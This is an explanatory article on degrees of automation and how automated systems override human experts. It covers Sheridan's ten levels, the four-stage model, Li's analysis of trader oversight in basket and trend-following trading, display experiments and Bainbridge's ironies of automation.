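# Degrees of automation and how automated systems override human experts

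## What a degree of automation is

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do, and most automated systems do only part of it. A program may gather the facts and leave the judgement to a person, or make the judgement and leave a person to act on it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, use the term *degree of automation* for how much of a task the machine does and how far through the task its work extends. The degree matters most when the person using the machine is an expert, such as a pilot, a doctor or a trader, because it determines where the expert's judgement can still change the outcome.

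Suppose a trader at an investment firm wants the firm to own 50,000 shares of a company. The trader needs to place an order, an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, often at a stated price. The order goes to an exchange, the marketplace that matches buyers with sellers. With the least automation, the trader reads the prices, chooses a quantity and a price, types the order and sends it. With more automation, a program watches the market and suggests an order, which the trader can type in or ignore. At the next degree, the program fills in the order and sends it only if the trader clicks to approve it. At a higher degree, it sends the order after ten seconds unless the trader cancels it. With the most automation, a trading algorithm picks the share, the quantity and the moment, and sends the order without anyone's approval. The trader finds out from a change in the firm's position,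 the amount of the share it holds or owes. The exchange may receive exactly the same order in every case. In most firms, a program also checks each order against a trading limit, a ceiling the firm sets on the size of an order or a position.

Yeti Li's 2017 doctoral dissertation at the University of Waterloo, with a companion paper by Li and Burns from the same year, models who does what in automated trading and tests displays for the people who supervise it. A review by Leaver and Reader, dated between 2014 and 2016 in different catalogues, examines traders' non-technical skills, which are the cognitive and social skills that support technical skill. Neither Li's work nor the review shows machines overriding traders. The evidence of automated systems overriding human experts comes mostly from aviation, medicine, insurance and hiring, and from records of trading incidents.

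### The ten levels

Engineers used to assign each function wholly and permanently to either people or machines. In 1951, Paul Fitts edited a list of the strengths of people, including judgement, improvisation and inductive reasoning, and of machines, including speed, force and repetition, so that designers could give each function to whichever did it better. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes two cruder methods: automating everything that technology allows and leaving people the rest, or automating whatever costs less than an operator.

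Sheridan and Verplank (1978) needed a finer distinction for *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, their study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of how deep they could go, and no robot could yet do one-off jobs on the seabed alone, so the practical designs lay between manual control and autonomy. Sheridan and Verplank divided this range into ten levels. Their table ran to three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version that Sheridan published in 1992. Its levels are, in substance, as follows.

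| Level | What the machine does | What the person has left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | The whole task |
| 2 | Lists every option | Choosing and acting |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | Choosing and acting |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepting or rejecting it, and acting |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person agrees | Consent |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects within a set time | A veto |
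| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Information afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Information on request |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its own rules call for it | Whatever the machine reports |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone | Nothing |

Levels 5 and 6 differ only in what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the trader has gone for coffee, a level 5 system leaves the order unsent, while a level 6 system sends it to the exchange. For Inagaki, the person holds final authority only up to level 5, so a design at level 6 or above violates the principle of human-centred automation, which reserves that authority for a human operator. This is a strict reading, since a person with a veto can still stop the action. But the scale doesn't specify how long the person has to use the veto. Ten seconds may be plenty of time to stop one large order, but too little to be of use when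 a program sends hundreds of orders in that time.

Designers still have reasons to go past level 5. Inagaki quotes William Rouse's 1988 argument that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for managing the aid, and that someone with time to instruct and monitor it could probably do the job without it. Asking for consent adds a task when people are least able to take it on. Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated part of a nuclear plant's emergency procedure at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 gave the lightest mental load.

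From level 7 upwards, the person only learns what the machine has done, and the levels differ in how reliably the person finds out. A trader at level 7 gets a confirmation of every order, at level 8 has to open a log to see the orders, and at level 9 sees only the orders that the program flags. The scale therefore measures three different things. The low levels differ in how much of the choosing the machine does, the middle levels in what permission it needs to act, and levels 7 to 9 in how it reports its actions.

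### Four stages, and a profile instead of a number

The ten levels mostly concern choosing and acting, but a person or machine must first find out what is going on. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation. The stages are information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. In trading, these are roughly collecting prices and news, forecasting from them, choosing an order, and sending it to the exchange.

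Inagaki's cockpit examples show how much automation can do before any decision is made. If an engine catches fire late in the takeoff run, the sensors may detect it at once, but the fire bell may not sound until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet. This is a high level of automation in acquisition, because the system controls when the pilots learn of the fire, though it doesn't decide what to do about it. A terrain warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a database and colours high ground red automates analysis. A collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb automates decision selection. Pilots are supposed to start the manoeuvre within five seconds but may disregard the advice if they are certain it is wrong, so Inagaki puts the system at level 4. The system cannot move the controls, so the crew must carry out the manoeuvre.

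A degree of automation combines stage and level. It is higher when the machine does more within a stage or when its work extends to later stages. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019) summarises Wickens's view that the degree emerges from stages and levels together. An analyst therefore has no separate quantity to measure, and in practice the result is a row of four entries, one for each stage.

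Each stage of getting a firm into the position it wants in one share can be graded from 0 (the machine does nothing) to 3 (the machine does everything). A forecasting tool gathers all the data, produces the forecast and suggests an order, which the trader types in by hand. With an execution algorithm, the trader enters what to buy and how much, and the algorithm sends the order to the exchange in small pieces over the day, tracking prices and volumes in that one share. A fully automatic trading algorithm carries out every stage.

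| System | Acquisition | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tool | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Execution algorithm | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Fully automatic algorithm | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

One system clearly has a higher degree of automation than another only if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. The fully automatic algorithm has the highest degree, because it equals or beats the other two systems in every column. The forecasting tool and the execution algorithm can't be ranked this way. Adding up the columns gives the tool 7 and the algorithm 5, but if action counts three times because it is the stage where money moves, the tool still has 7 and the algorithm has 11. The framework doesn't set those weights, and the grades are only ranks, so the sums have no real meaning anyway. The definition doesn't settle the order either, because the tool does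 more but the algorithm works at a later stage.

The entries also depend on how the analyst defines the task. The execution algorithm gets a 0 for decision because the trader chose which stock to trade and how much. But the algorithm chooses when to send each piece of the order and how large to make it, and an analyst who counts those choices as decisions will give it a higher grade.

Uneven profiles also occur outside finance. A committee of the US National Research Council recommended one for future air traffic control, with a high level of automation for acquisition and analysis but human controllers still making the decisions, apart from certain aids. Pilots were responsible for the action, and they hand much of it to autopilots. In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) found signs of a less deliberate uneven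 profile. They analysed a telephone survey that asked more than 8,000 employees in Germany how often technology gave them instructions, for example about the next step of their work. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the answers averaged about 2.3 for information and communication systems and 2.2 for machines. Niehaus and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of workplace automation concerns decisions, while people carry out the actions, which is close to the reverse of the execution algorithm. The figures are better evidence that this pattern exists than of how common it is, because the survey measured how often technology gave instructions, not how much of the physical work machines had already taken over.

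A system's automation profile can change during use. Airline pilots usually steer the aircraft themselves at takeoff, let the automation control the vertical path during the climb and both the vertical and lateral paths in cruise, and may take back control of either one for the descent. Aegis, a naval defence system, can be set so that the operator controls everything, so that the weapon process runs automatically but the operator must press the fire button, or so that the system defends the ship with no operator involved.

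Any single scale also implies that the person loses whatever control the machine gains. Shneiderman (2020) rejects this and treats the level of automation and the level of human control as two dimensions, aiming to make both high. A trader has far more control over an execution algorithm with a clear display and a stop button that works at once than over one that runs unseen, even though both have the same automation grades.

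### The dispute over whether levels are useful

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to an article in which Kaber defended levels of automation while conceding a good deal to their critics. In one of the harshest replies, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of simulator studies of process control and were willing to consider abandoning the concept of levels altogether.

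Part of their case is what happened when practitioners tried to use levels of automation. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration reported in 2013 that several airlines had first defined cockpit automation in their policies as a simple ladder. But pilots can select the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight management computer independently, in combinations that form no single sequence. After experience in training and in flight, the airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. Drilling engineers also found the levels unhelpful. At a workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, said a technical group had discussed two versions of the levels over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody did. When Jamieson, who was there,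 asked him to confirm this, Chapman replied that the engineers considered the concept an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that anyone can predict how a given level of automation will affect the people who work with the system. Designers need to know this when they choose a level. The main meta-analysis, by Onnasch and colleagues in 2014, pooled 18 experiments, only four of which had participants other than students. In realistic work settings, Jamieson and Skraaning find little sign of the predicted effects. They do not expect finer levels to help, because researchers who keep adding scales for each stage and subsystem will end up describing every system separately, with no general rule to offer designers.

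According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber defended levels as "handy", said that designers have nothing better, and argued that the car industry's adoption of a scale for driving automation shows their worth. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the industry's scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which do intervene in the driving, and that the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep a theory that fails. Kaber claims less in his 2019 slides, where he places levels in the concept phase, when a team is working out which functions a person or a machine could feasibly take. For detailed design, he wants more descriptive levels, with outcomes projected from data on older systems, used alongside several other methods. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also argues that a degree-of-automation model, simplified in some respects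 and elaborated in others, can meet some of the concerns about design.

Sheridan, whose 1978 scale began this work but was never meant as a design method, was less hopeful. In a passage from the special issue quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he wrote that a science of dividing functions between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective", and he expected the design of large systems to keep relying mostly on experience, art and trial and error.

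The airlines' complaint applies more to a single ladder than to the four-stage profile, which can record the independent combinations they described. The objection about prediction is harder to answer, and Kaber partly concedes it by retreating to the concept phase. Describing a system is easier than predicting how people will perform with it. According to Kaber's summary, Mary Cummings, another commentator, saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems. But a classification is enough to establish who makes which decision.

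### Three meanings of "override"

Even as a classification, the ten levels are incomplete, because no level covers a machine that stops a person. They describe a machine that proposes or acts, and a person who permits the action, stops it or is told about it.

An override occurs when one party's decision replaces the other's, and either the person or the machine can override the other. Inagaki uses "supervisory override" for a pilot who adds force to the controls because the autopilot's manoeuvre seems unsatisfactory. When the machine's decision prevails over the expert's, "override" can refer to three quite different events.

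The machine may block or reverse something that the person has done. In trading, a hard block rejects any order above the trading limit, whatever the trader wants, so it could stop a trader who types 500,000 shares instead of 50,000. A soft block only gives a warning, which the trader can dismiss. Reversal is rarer, but Inagaki argues for it using the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilots began to climb as soon as the ground warning sounded, but they failed to retract the speed brake, which they had extended earlier to descend. Hardly anyone would want maximum thrust and the speed brake together, so Inagaki suggests that the automation could reasonably have retracted the brake, undoing the pilots' earlier action to serve their latest intention.

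The machine may instead act before the person has time to decide, as Aegis does in its fully automatic mode, so there is no human decision to overrule. An automatic ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft warns the pilot to pull up and takes control if the pilot does not respond. Inagaki puts this system at level 6, which fits if the warning counts as the pilot's chance to object. An analyst who considered only the takeover, which needs no one's permission, might put it at level 7.

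The person may also defer, adopting the machine's answer while keeping the power to decide. The levels on the scale don't show whether this is happening. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (2025), Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke applied the levels to AI systems that offer a recommendation with an explanation. They cite studies in which the explanations persuaded users and led them to rely too much on the system. They argue that such designs often automate the analysis they were supposed to support, because the person starts from the machine's answer and has to reason backwards from it. A trader who has approved every suggested order for a month is still working at level 5, even though a level 7 program would have sent the same orders to the exchange.

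## Li's study of who does what in automated trading

Grading a system at each of the four stages gives a useful summary, but a trader who has to step in needs to know which jobs they must now do themselves. In *Exploring Automated Trading*, Li (2017) worked this out for two trading systems. Li described the work as if no automation existed, then shaded each part of the description according to who does it. Only the shading differs between systems, so an analyst can overlay the descriptions and see which jobs have moved.

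The approach extends cognitive work analysis, which Jens Rasmussen began and Kim Vicente set out in a 1999 book. Cognitive work analysis starts from the constraints on a job, such as the law or the money available, because a list of correct steps helps little in a situation that nobody foresaw. *Understanding automated financial trading using work domain analysis* (2015) was a first attempt to apply it to automated trading, motivated partly by recent market crashes, which had shown that automation could start violent price movements. Li, Burns and Hu (2016) then introduced the shading by stage in *Representing Stages and Levels of Automation on a Decision Ladder*, using the same two systems that the dissertation develops.

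### The abstraction hierarchy and the decision ladder

Li's model consists of two drawings. One, the abstraction hierarchy, charts the work in five levels, with purposes at the top and physical details at the bottom. Lines link each item upwards to the reason for it and downwards to the means of achieving it. For example, a trader sells shares to keep gains and losses in balance, and needs an order, an exchange and a buyer to do it.

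The table gives the main contents of each level and the party Li assigns to it in each system. "Divided" means that the trader is responsible for some items at that level and the automation for others.

| Level | Contents in trading | Basket trading | Trend-following trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Making the most profit; obeying the law and market rules | Trader | Algorithm pursues profit; trader answers for the law |
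| Abstract function | Balance of gains and losses; ethics; regulation; flows of money and information | Trader | Algorithm balances gains and losses; trader keeps ethics and regulation |
| Generalised function | Buying, selling, obtaining market information, planning strategies | Divided | Divided; algorithm buys and sells |
| Physical function | Exchanges, orders, accounts, positions, brokers | Divided | Divided; trader keeps the position |
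| Physical form | Prices, volumes, times, costs | Divided | Divided; algorithm handles prices, trader handles costs |

The two systems differ most at the highest levels. In basket trading, the machine helps with the lower levels, and people remain responsible for every purpose and principle. In trend-following trading, the algorithm takes over the pursuit of profit, but the trader is still responsible for the legality of the orders it chooses. Profit and legality can conflict. Li lists the risk of spoofing as one reason a trader might take a judgement back from an algorithm. Spoofing is the illegal practice of creating a false appearance of supply or demand to profit from other traders' reactions.

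The decision ladder, which Rasmussen devised in 1974, follows a single task from beginning to end. Its steps run up one side and down the other. On the way up, the worker notices an alert, gathers observations and identifies the system's state. At the top, the worker interprets what that state means and weighs it against the goal. On the way down, the worker defines a task, formulates a procedure and executes it. In trading, the last three steps are deciding to buy or sell, filling in the details of the order, and sending it.

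Li marks the four stages of automation on this ladder. Acquisition covers noticing the alert and gathering observations, analysis covers identifying the state, decision selection covers interpreting and evaluating, and action covers the whole downward side.

A decision doesn't have to use every step of the ladder. A professional who recognises a pattern in a price chart can go straight from the state of the market to an order, while a novice has to go over the top of the ladder and think through the options. The ladder shows these shortcuts as lines between its two sides. Automation can also take shortcuts when its designers have settled a question in advance, so the program doesn't have to consider it again.

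### Basket trading

In basket trading, a trader wants to hold a set of products in fixed proportions, and buys or sells them all at the same time so that price movements don't change the proportions. E. P. Chan, whose 2009 book on quantitative trading supplied much of the material for both of Li's examples, says basket trading systems run only a few times a day.

The trader knows the goal from the start, because the trader or the firm has normally already set the proportions. The trader defines the task by choosing the criteria for a shortlist of products. The trader must also stay within position limits, which cap how much of a product anyone may hold, and may adjust the purchase to do so.

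Acquisition is partly automated. The trader downloads historical market data by hand at the start of the day, and a script sorts, ranks and selects from it. Analysis is automated. The software looks up financial information about the shortlisted companies, and the algorithm generates a basket of orders that should produce the desired proportions. The trader makes the decision. Market conditions may have changed since the data arrived, so the trader has to consider the consequences of sending the orders now, and no order reaches the exchange until the trader submits it. Action is partly automated, since the trader sets the details of the orders and the broker's software sends them.

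The arrangement can fail when the exchange can't fill the whole basket. Suppose the trader wants $100,000 of shares, with 50% in a bank, 30% in a retailer and 20% in an oil company, and the exchange rejects the order for the retailer. The firm now holds $70,000 of shares, 71% of it in the bank, and has lost much of the diversification that was meant to protect it. The firm can also be exposed even if every order goes through, if the trader chose the wrong proportions.

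The algorithm cannot diagnose the fault, so the trader has to investigate. The broker's software delivers the alert, which may include the quantity left unfilled and a reason for the rejection. The trader may be able to correct an order that names a product the exchange doesn't recognise, but may give up on restoring the proportions for now if too few people are selling. A trader who has met the same fault before can recognise it and go straight to the remedy. Once the trader has decided, the trading platform works out the orders and sends them, or keeps the holdings as they are.

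### Trend-following trading

A trend-following system watches the market continuously and trades whenever prices satisfy a rule. Li gives a hypothetical example described by experts at a trading software company. The system buys when the average price over the past 50 days crosses above the average over the past 200 days, which suggests that the price is rising, and the relative strength index is below 30. This index compares recent rises with recent falls on a scale from 0 to 100, and traders read a value below 30 as a sign that a share has fallen too far. The two conditions will seldom hold together, so the rule is more useful as an illustration than as a strategy. When both hold, the algorithm buys in ten rounds, choosing a random quantity between 400 and 800 shares each time.

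Automation performs nearly all of the work at every stage. A live feed supplies prices. The trader may watch them but contributes nothing that the algorithm needs. The algorithm calculates the averages and the index, compares them with the rule, sets the size of each order and sends it, all within milliseconds. It never offers the trader a choice of trades, and it does nothing if there is no signal.

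People do their part before the system starts trading. A developer writes the algorithm. At the start of the day, the trader downloads data, discusses strategy with other traders and clients, and starts the programs. The trader also sets how many trading cycles the system may run before it stops.

While the system runs, the trader can cancel or change an order, sell off the position, or stop the system with what Li calls a "panic button". The trader can't change the algorithm's criterion in real time. In Li's model, therefore, the trader can override the algorithm, but not the reverse. But the algorithm sends orders without waiting for an objection, as it would at level 7 or above on the ten-level scale. Pressing the button stops further orders but can't recall one that the exchange has already filled.

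Under the buying rule, if every size from 400 to 800 is equally likely, an order averages 600 shares and ten orders come to about 6,000. In an invented example, a fault multiplies each order by ten and the trader stops the system after four orders. By then the firm has bought about 24,000 shares, four times what it should have bought in the whole run. Stopping the system keeps the firm from buying about 36,000 more, but the trader still has to deal with the 24,000, probably by selling most of them at whatever price buyers offer. If all ten orders leave within a second, the trader can't stop any of them and the firm holds about 60,000 shares.

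A tenfold fault is easy to see because no correct order exceeds 800 shares. If the fault instead multiplied each order by 1.5, another invented figure, the orders would range from 600 to 1,200 shares and the run would buy about 9,000. About a third of the orders would be for 800 shares or fewer and would look normal. A trader who glanced at a single order could easily miss the problem, especially because the sizes are random.

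Li considers three kinds of disturbance: bugs, outside events such as political upheavals, and illiquidity. Illiquidity is a shortage of people willing to trade, which opens a gap between the price a trader intends and the price the trader gets. It is a particular problem for this algorithm, because the algorithm profits from small price movements and needs to get in and out of the market at will. If illiquidity affects many products at once, as in the crash of 6 May 2010, most of the trading systems in the market can fail together.

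The trader then has to work out what has gone wrong and how badly. The trader must check several shares and market indexes to tell whether a shortage affects one share or the whole market, and must find out whether the exchange has already processed the algorithm's latest orders, since the right response depends on what the firm now owns. Li describes the judgement at the top of the ladder as extremely time-consuming in these conditions. Designers can spare the trader some of it by programming a precautionary trade for extreme conditions, but only for those they anticipate.

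The trader has few remedies. They can adjust the system's settings, for example by adding an offset to the rule about the two averages, or decide on a stop order, which limits the loss by selling once the price falls to a set point. In Li's drawing, the algorithm then works out the details of the stop order. This is reasonable if the trouble came from the market, but if a bug is producing wrong quantities, the faulty program would also be calculating the size of the stop order. A sensible trader would then shut the program down and sell by hand.

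### What the trader takes back

Li's four ladders, one for routine operation and one for an unanticipated situation in each system, fit into a single table.

| Step on the ladder | Basket, routine | Basket, unanticipated | Trend, routine | Trend, unanticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Trader | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Observe | Machine | Trader | Skipped; trader may watch | Trader |
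| Identify the state | Machine | Trader | Machine | Trader |
| Interpret and evaluate | Trader | Trader | Machine | Trader |
| Define the task | Trader | Trader | Machine | Trader |
| Formulate the procedure | Trader | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| Execute | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

When something goes wrong in either system, the machine raises the alert, the trader performs the next four steps, and the machine prepares and sends the orders. This changes the trader's work more in trend following than in basket trading. A basket trader performs four steps on an ordinary day, and two of them, interpreting and defining the task, are also among the four required in an emergency. A trend-following trader goes from no required steps to four, while the algorithm may still be sending orders.

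The trend-following trader is also likely to face a harder problem, because an algorithm that handles small fluctuations well leaves people only the disturbances it can't handle, such as a change in the liquidity of the whole market. The trader therefore has to deal with difficult cases without having practised on easy ones. These are predictions from a model of the work, and Li's drawings can't show how well real traders would perform. Experiments on the trade-off between smooth routine operation and recovery from failure provide more direct evidence about performance.

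### Weaknesses of the model

For simplicity, the shading assigns each function wholly to the trader or wholly to the automation, though Li allows that an analyst could add shared functions. Even in basket trading, the simpler system, this split is a problem. The model classes the decision as not automated because the trader decides on every trade, but the algorithm generates the orders before the trader reviews and submits them. That looks like level 5 on the ten-level scale, which requires only the person's consent. The trader does have the final say and chose the proportions that the algorithm works towards. But the shading, like the ten levels, can't show how carefully the trader reviews each basket.

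The shading also hides differences between algorithms. A program that follows a fixed rule, such as "if the price does this, buy", would fill the same box on the ladder as a machine-learning system that can find new options on its own. A trader could predict what the fixed rule will do by reading it, but would find it much harder to predict what the learned system will do or judge when to stop it.

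An older way to include automation in these drawings is to make a separate model of the machine. Mazaeva and Bisantz did this in 2007 for a digital camera, with one hierarchy for the camera's parts and another for the automation that controls them. Li's single drawing is better suited to a system whose degree of automation varies, because the analyst only has to change the shading. Separate models are better where the operator must diagnose or repair the automation, because they describe how the machine works. This matters for trend-following trading, where one of the expected disturbances is a bug in the algorithm. The shaded ladder shows that the trader must find the bug but gives little help in finding it.

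The evidence for the shading is also limited. Finance firms guard the details of their systems, and Li had little opportunity to observe professional traders. Li based the allocation of functions on published descriptions, time spent at a trading software company in Kitchener, Ontario, and discussions with traders there. The company, Quantica Trading, was also a partner in the research project, which ran from July 2013 to December 2017 according to the University of Waterloo's *Finance* page. Where the literature didn't specify who performed a function, Li relied on the company's experts. One of the most important entries in the hierarchy comes from them: the trader is responsible for keeping the trend-following system within the law. A firm whose software checks every order against a trading limit has automated part of that job, so another analyst might reasonably mark it as shared.

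The central comparison still holds, because an analyst could move several boxes from one party to the other and find that the trend-following trader still has more tasks to take back. But the drawings are best read as a careful account of how such systems ought to work, checked with people from one company.

### Displays for people who monitor an algorithm

The model's practical purpose was to design better screens. An ecological display shows the constraints and relationships in the work, so the user can see how one thing affects another without calculating it. Designers can use the abstraction hierarchy to decide which relationships to include. For instance, a trader's position is connected to the market price, the order price and the price of the holdings, so a display might combine the market and portfolio in one picture instead of in separate panels.

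The shading also shows what the user needs from that picture. In trend-following trading, the position belongs to the trader but the algorithm handles the prices. The trader can't control those prices, so the display should also show what the algorithm is doing with them. Some quantities, such as the rate of profit over seconds or milliseconds, change too quickly for a person to follow, so the algorithm has to track them and the designer must decide how to summarise them.

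*Ecological interface design for financial trading* (2017) tested such a display on 24 students, who traded one product themselves in a simulator that replayed a real market. Each student used both a conventional display and the ecological one, and the order varied to cancel out the effect of practice. The conventional display had panels for the market, the portfolio, past trades and commands. The ecological display added a graphic showing how the market, the portfolio and the student's trades affected one another.

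The graphic made no difference to trading performance, but the students held significantly larger positions when they had it. Larger positions magnify both gains and losses, so the students took more risk without earning more. They were also more likely to hold on to their portfolio when it was making a profit than when it was roughly breaking even. The experiment doesn't show why the graphic led to larger positions, but people who can see how their trades affect the portfolio may feel more in control and therefore bet more.

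The dissertation reports two experiments on trend-following trading, using a simulation called AUTRASS. In the first, Li compared two degrees of automation. Under moderate automation, participants carried out a flexible trading task. Under high automation, they monitored an unfamiliar algorithm trading in a similar market and tried to detect faults. Li tested each degree with a conventional display, similar to current trading screens, and with an ecological display, which made four conditions for the 24 participants.

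Li expected the ecological displays to improve performance and situation awareness and to encourage riskier actions, without increasing workload. The displays did not improve trading in the moderate configuration or fault detection in the high one. Situation awareness and workload appeared to trade off against each other between the two configurations, and the displays had no evident effect on this trade-off. As Li predicted, participants made riskier trading decisions with the ecological displays.

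Li concluded that flaws in the automation's design might have prevented the displays from helping. For a second experiment with 24 new participants, Li removed those flaws and left the displays unchanged. Li also added an adaptive configuration, in which the division of work could change during use, alongside the improved high configuration. The riskier trading appeared again, but this time the ecological display significantly improved fault detection in the high configuration.

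The contrast between the two experiments suggests that a good display can't make up for badly designed automation. This evidence is weaker than a single experiment would have provided, because both the participants and the algorithm changed. A significant result in one group of 24 but not in another doesn't show that the two groups differ significantly. With samples this small, the first experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The finding about risk is firmer because it recurred with new participants. The student experiment adds less support than an independent study would, because it came from the same project, had the same number of participants and may overlap with the dissertation's first experiment.

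Li concludes that ecological displays may encourage risky operation at a moderate degree of automation and may improve performance at a high one. If the results hold, the value of such a display depends on the user's job. A firm might give it to someone who supervises an algorithm and be more careful about giving it to someone who places the trades, although in many firms the same person does both.

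In *Improved Monitoring Performance of Financial Trading Algorithms Using a Graphical Display*, Li, Wang and Burns (2018) tested a hybrid display that added ecological graphics to conventional ones. They ran a pilot with an early version of a trading algorithm and a formal study with a modified version. Participants had a basic understanding of computer algorithms. The hybrid display helped them detect algorithm failures only when its conventional and ecological parts gave consistent support. A firm that adds a new graphic to an existing trading screen therefore can't assume it will help. If the chart seems to show a normal purchase and the graphic beside it a fault, the user has to work out which to believe before deciding whether to stop the algorithm.

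All these experiments were simulations, and none of the participants stood to lose a firm's money or a job. Professional traders know their markets better than students do and might spot a fault sooner, but they might also be more reluctant to stop an algorithm that has been making money. Small experiments with inexperienced users can show that a display changes behaviour, but they are a poor guide to how often a professional would catch a failing algorithm in time.

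Li's experiments also didn't compare people who could stop an algorithm with people who couldn't. *Humans in charge of trading robots* (Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, 2024) did, but to study market prices rather than fault detection. Students traded an asset whose true value they could calculate from its expected remaining payments. Markets of this kind regularly produce bubbles, in which the price rises far above that value. The students could trade by hand and also deploy simple trading algorithms. In some sessions they could halt or replace an algorithm whenever they liked. In others they couldn't halt it once it had started. In a third set they couldn't halt it either, and they paid a penalty if they didn't deploy one soon enough.

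Asparouhova and colleagues expected algorithms to reduce mispricing, especially when nobody could halt them, because traders who can't change their minds should think harder beforehand. But bubbles were as large and frequent as in sessions with only manual trading. Sudden crashes and surges were more common in the early rounds. Using an algorithm did not raise participants' average earnings, but those who also traded by hand while it ran earned more.

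The number of markets was small, with seven sessions in which students could halt their algorithms and three under each of the two stricter arrangements. The four manual sessions were held in 2017 and all the stricter ones in 2022 and 2023, so comparing them also means comparing different students several years apart. The higher earnings may simply reflect the skill of the people who chose to combine the two methods.

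Chan, whose book provided much of the basis for Li's two systems, is sceptical about intervening. Asparouhova and colleagues open their paper with Chan's advice that it is "seldom a good idea to manually override a model", however treacherous the market looks. A trader who follows this advice has the same panic button as any other trader in Li's model but will press it later, if at all.

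## How higher automation affects the person who must step in

A trader who rarely presses the panic button gets little practice in judging when to press it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial plants, where an operator watches an automatic control system and takes over if it can't handle a situation. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can, and the operator is left with whatever they couldn't automate. Something has usually gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the work requires more skill than usual, but the operator may have had few chances to use that skill for months or years.

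### From less practice to a late response

Bainbridge argues that physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only been watching a plant may control it like a beginner. Experienced operators changed a plant's output from one level to another smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners made it swing above and below the target. Losing this skill also makes a fault harder to diagnose, because the operator can't easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsy correction is making the output swing.

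Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this experience. Many supervisors in 1983 had once run their plants by hand, and Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on skills the next generation of operators would never acquire.

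A supervisor also pays less attention to the raw information. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance research that even a highly motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Having operators log the readings doesn't guarantee attention either, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

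Automation can hide a fault even from an operator who is watching for one. Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank at two metres by adjusting an inlet valve, and the tank starts to leak. The controller opens the valve a little wider, so the gauge still shows two metres. As the leak grows, the valve keeps opening, and the level starts to fall only when the valve can open no further. An operator working the valve by hand would have noticed earlier that the tank needed more and more water, but one who checks only the level discovers the leak when the valve can no longer make up for it.

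A supervisor who gets less practice and pays less attention has poorer situation awareness, which is the understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A person controlling a process builds this awareness from their own earlier predictions and decisions. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. In Li's trend-following system, a trader who has to step in may sell the wrong amount by acting at once, or sell too late by first checking what the firm owns.

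Even a skilled and attentive supervisor can't check every decision of a computer that works faster and uses more data than a person can. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge added that if a company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it isn't clear why the human's answer should prevail when the two disagree.

### The trade-off across 18 experiments

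Bainbridge supports her argument with examples and earlier studies. Testing her central prediction requires varying the degree of automation and measuring what happens when the automation fails. The 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey, whose predictions Jamieson and Skraaning doubt, covered experiments roughly of this kind.

Onnasch and colleagues expected more automation to improve routine work and reduce workload, but also to reduce situation awareness and worsen performance after a failure. Human factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The worse performance was expected during "return to manual", when a person takes back a task after the automation fails.

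Every experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked the systems within each experiment by degree, with manual work at 0. No experiment compared a high level of automation at an early stage with a low level at a late stage, so the researchers never had to rank a pair like the forecasting tool and the execution algorithm.

They then ranked the results, treating two systems as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if they show no overall relation. For example, if people handle a failure equally well with the two least automated of three systems and significantly worse with the third, tau is about −0.82. With only two systems, any significant decline gives −1, whether people respond one second later or a minute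 later. The averages therefore show how consistently an effect appeared, but little about its size.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | Better in 12, worse in one |
| Performance after failure | 9 | −0.34 | Worse in five |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower in six, higher in two |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower in five, higher in two |

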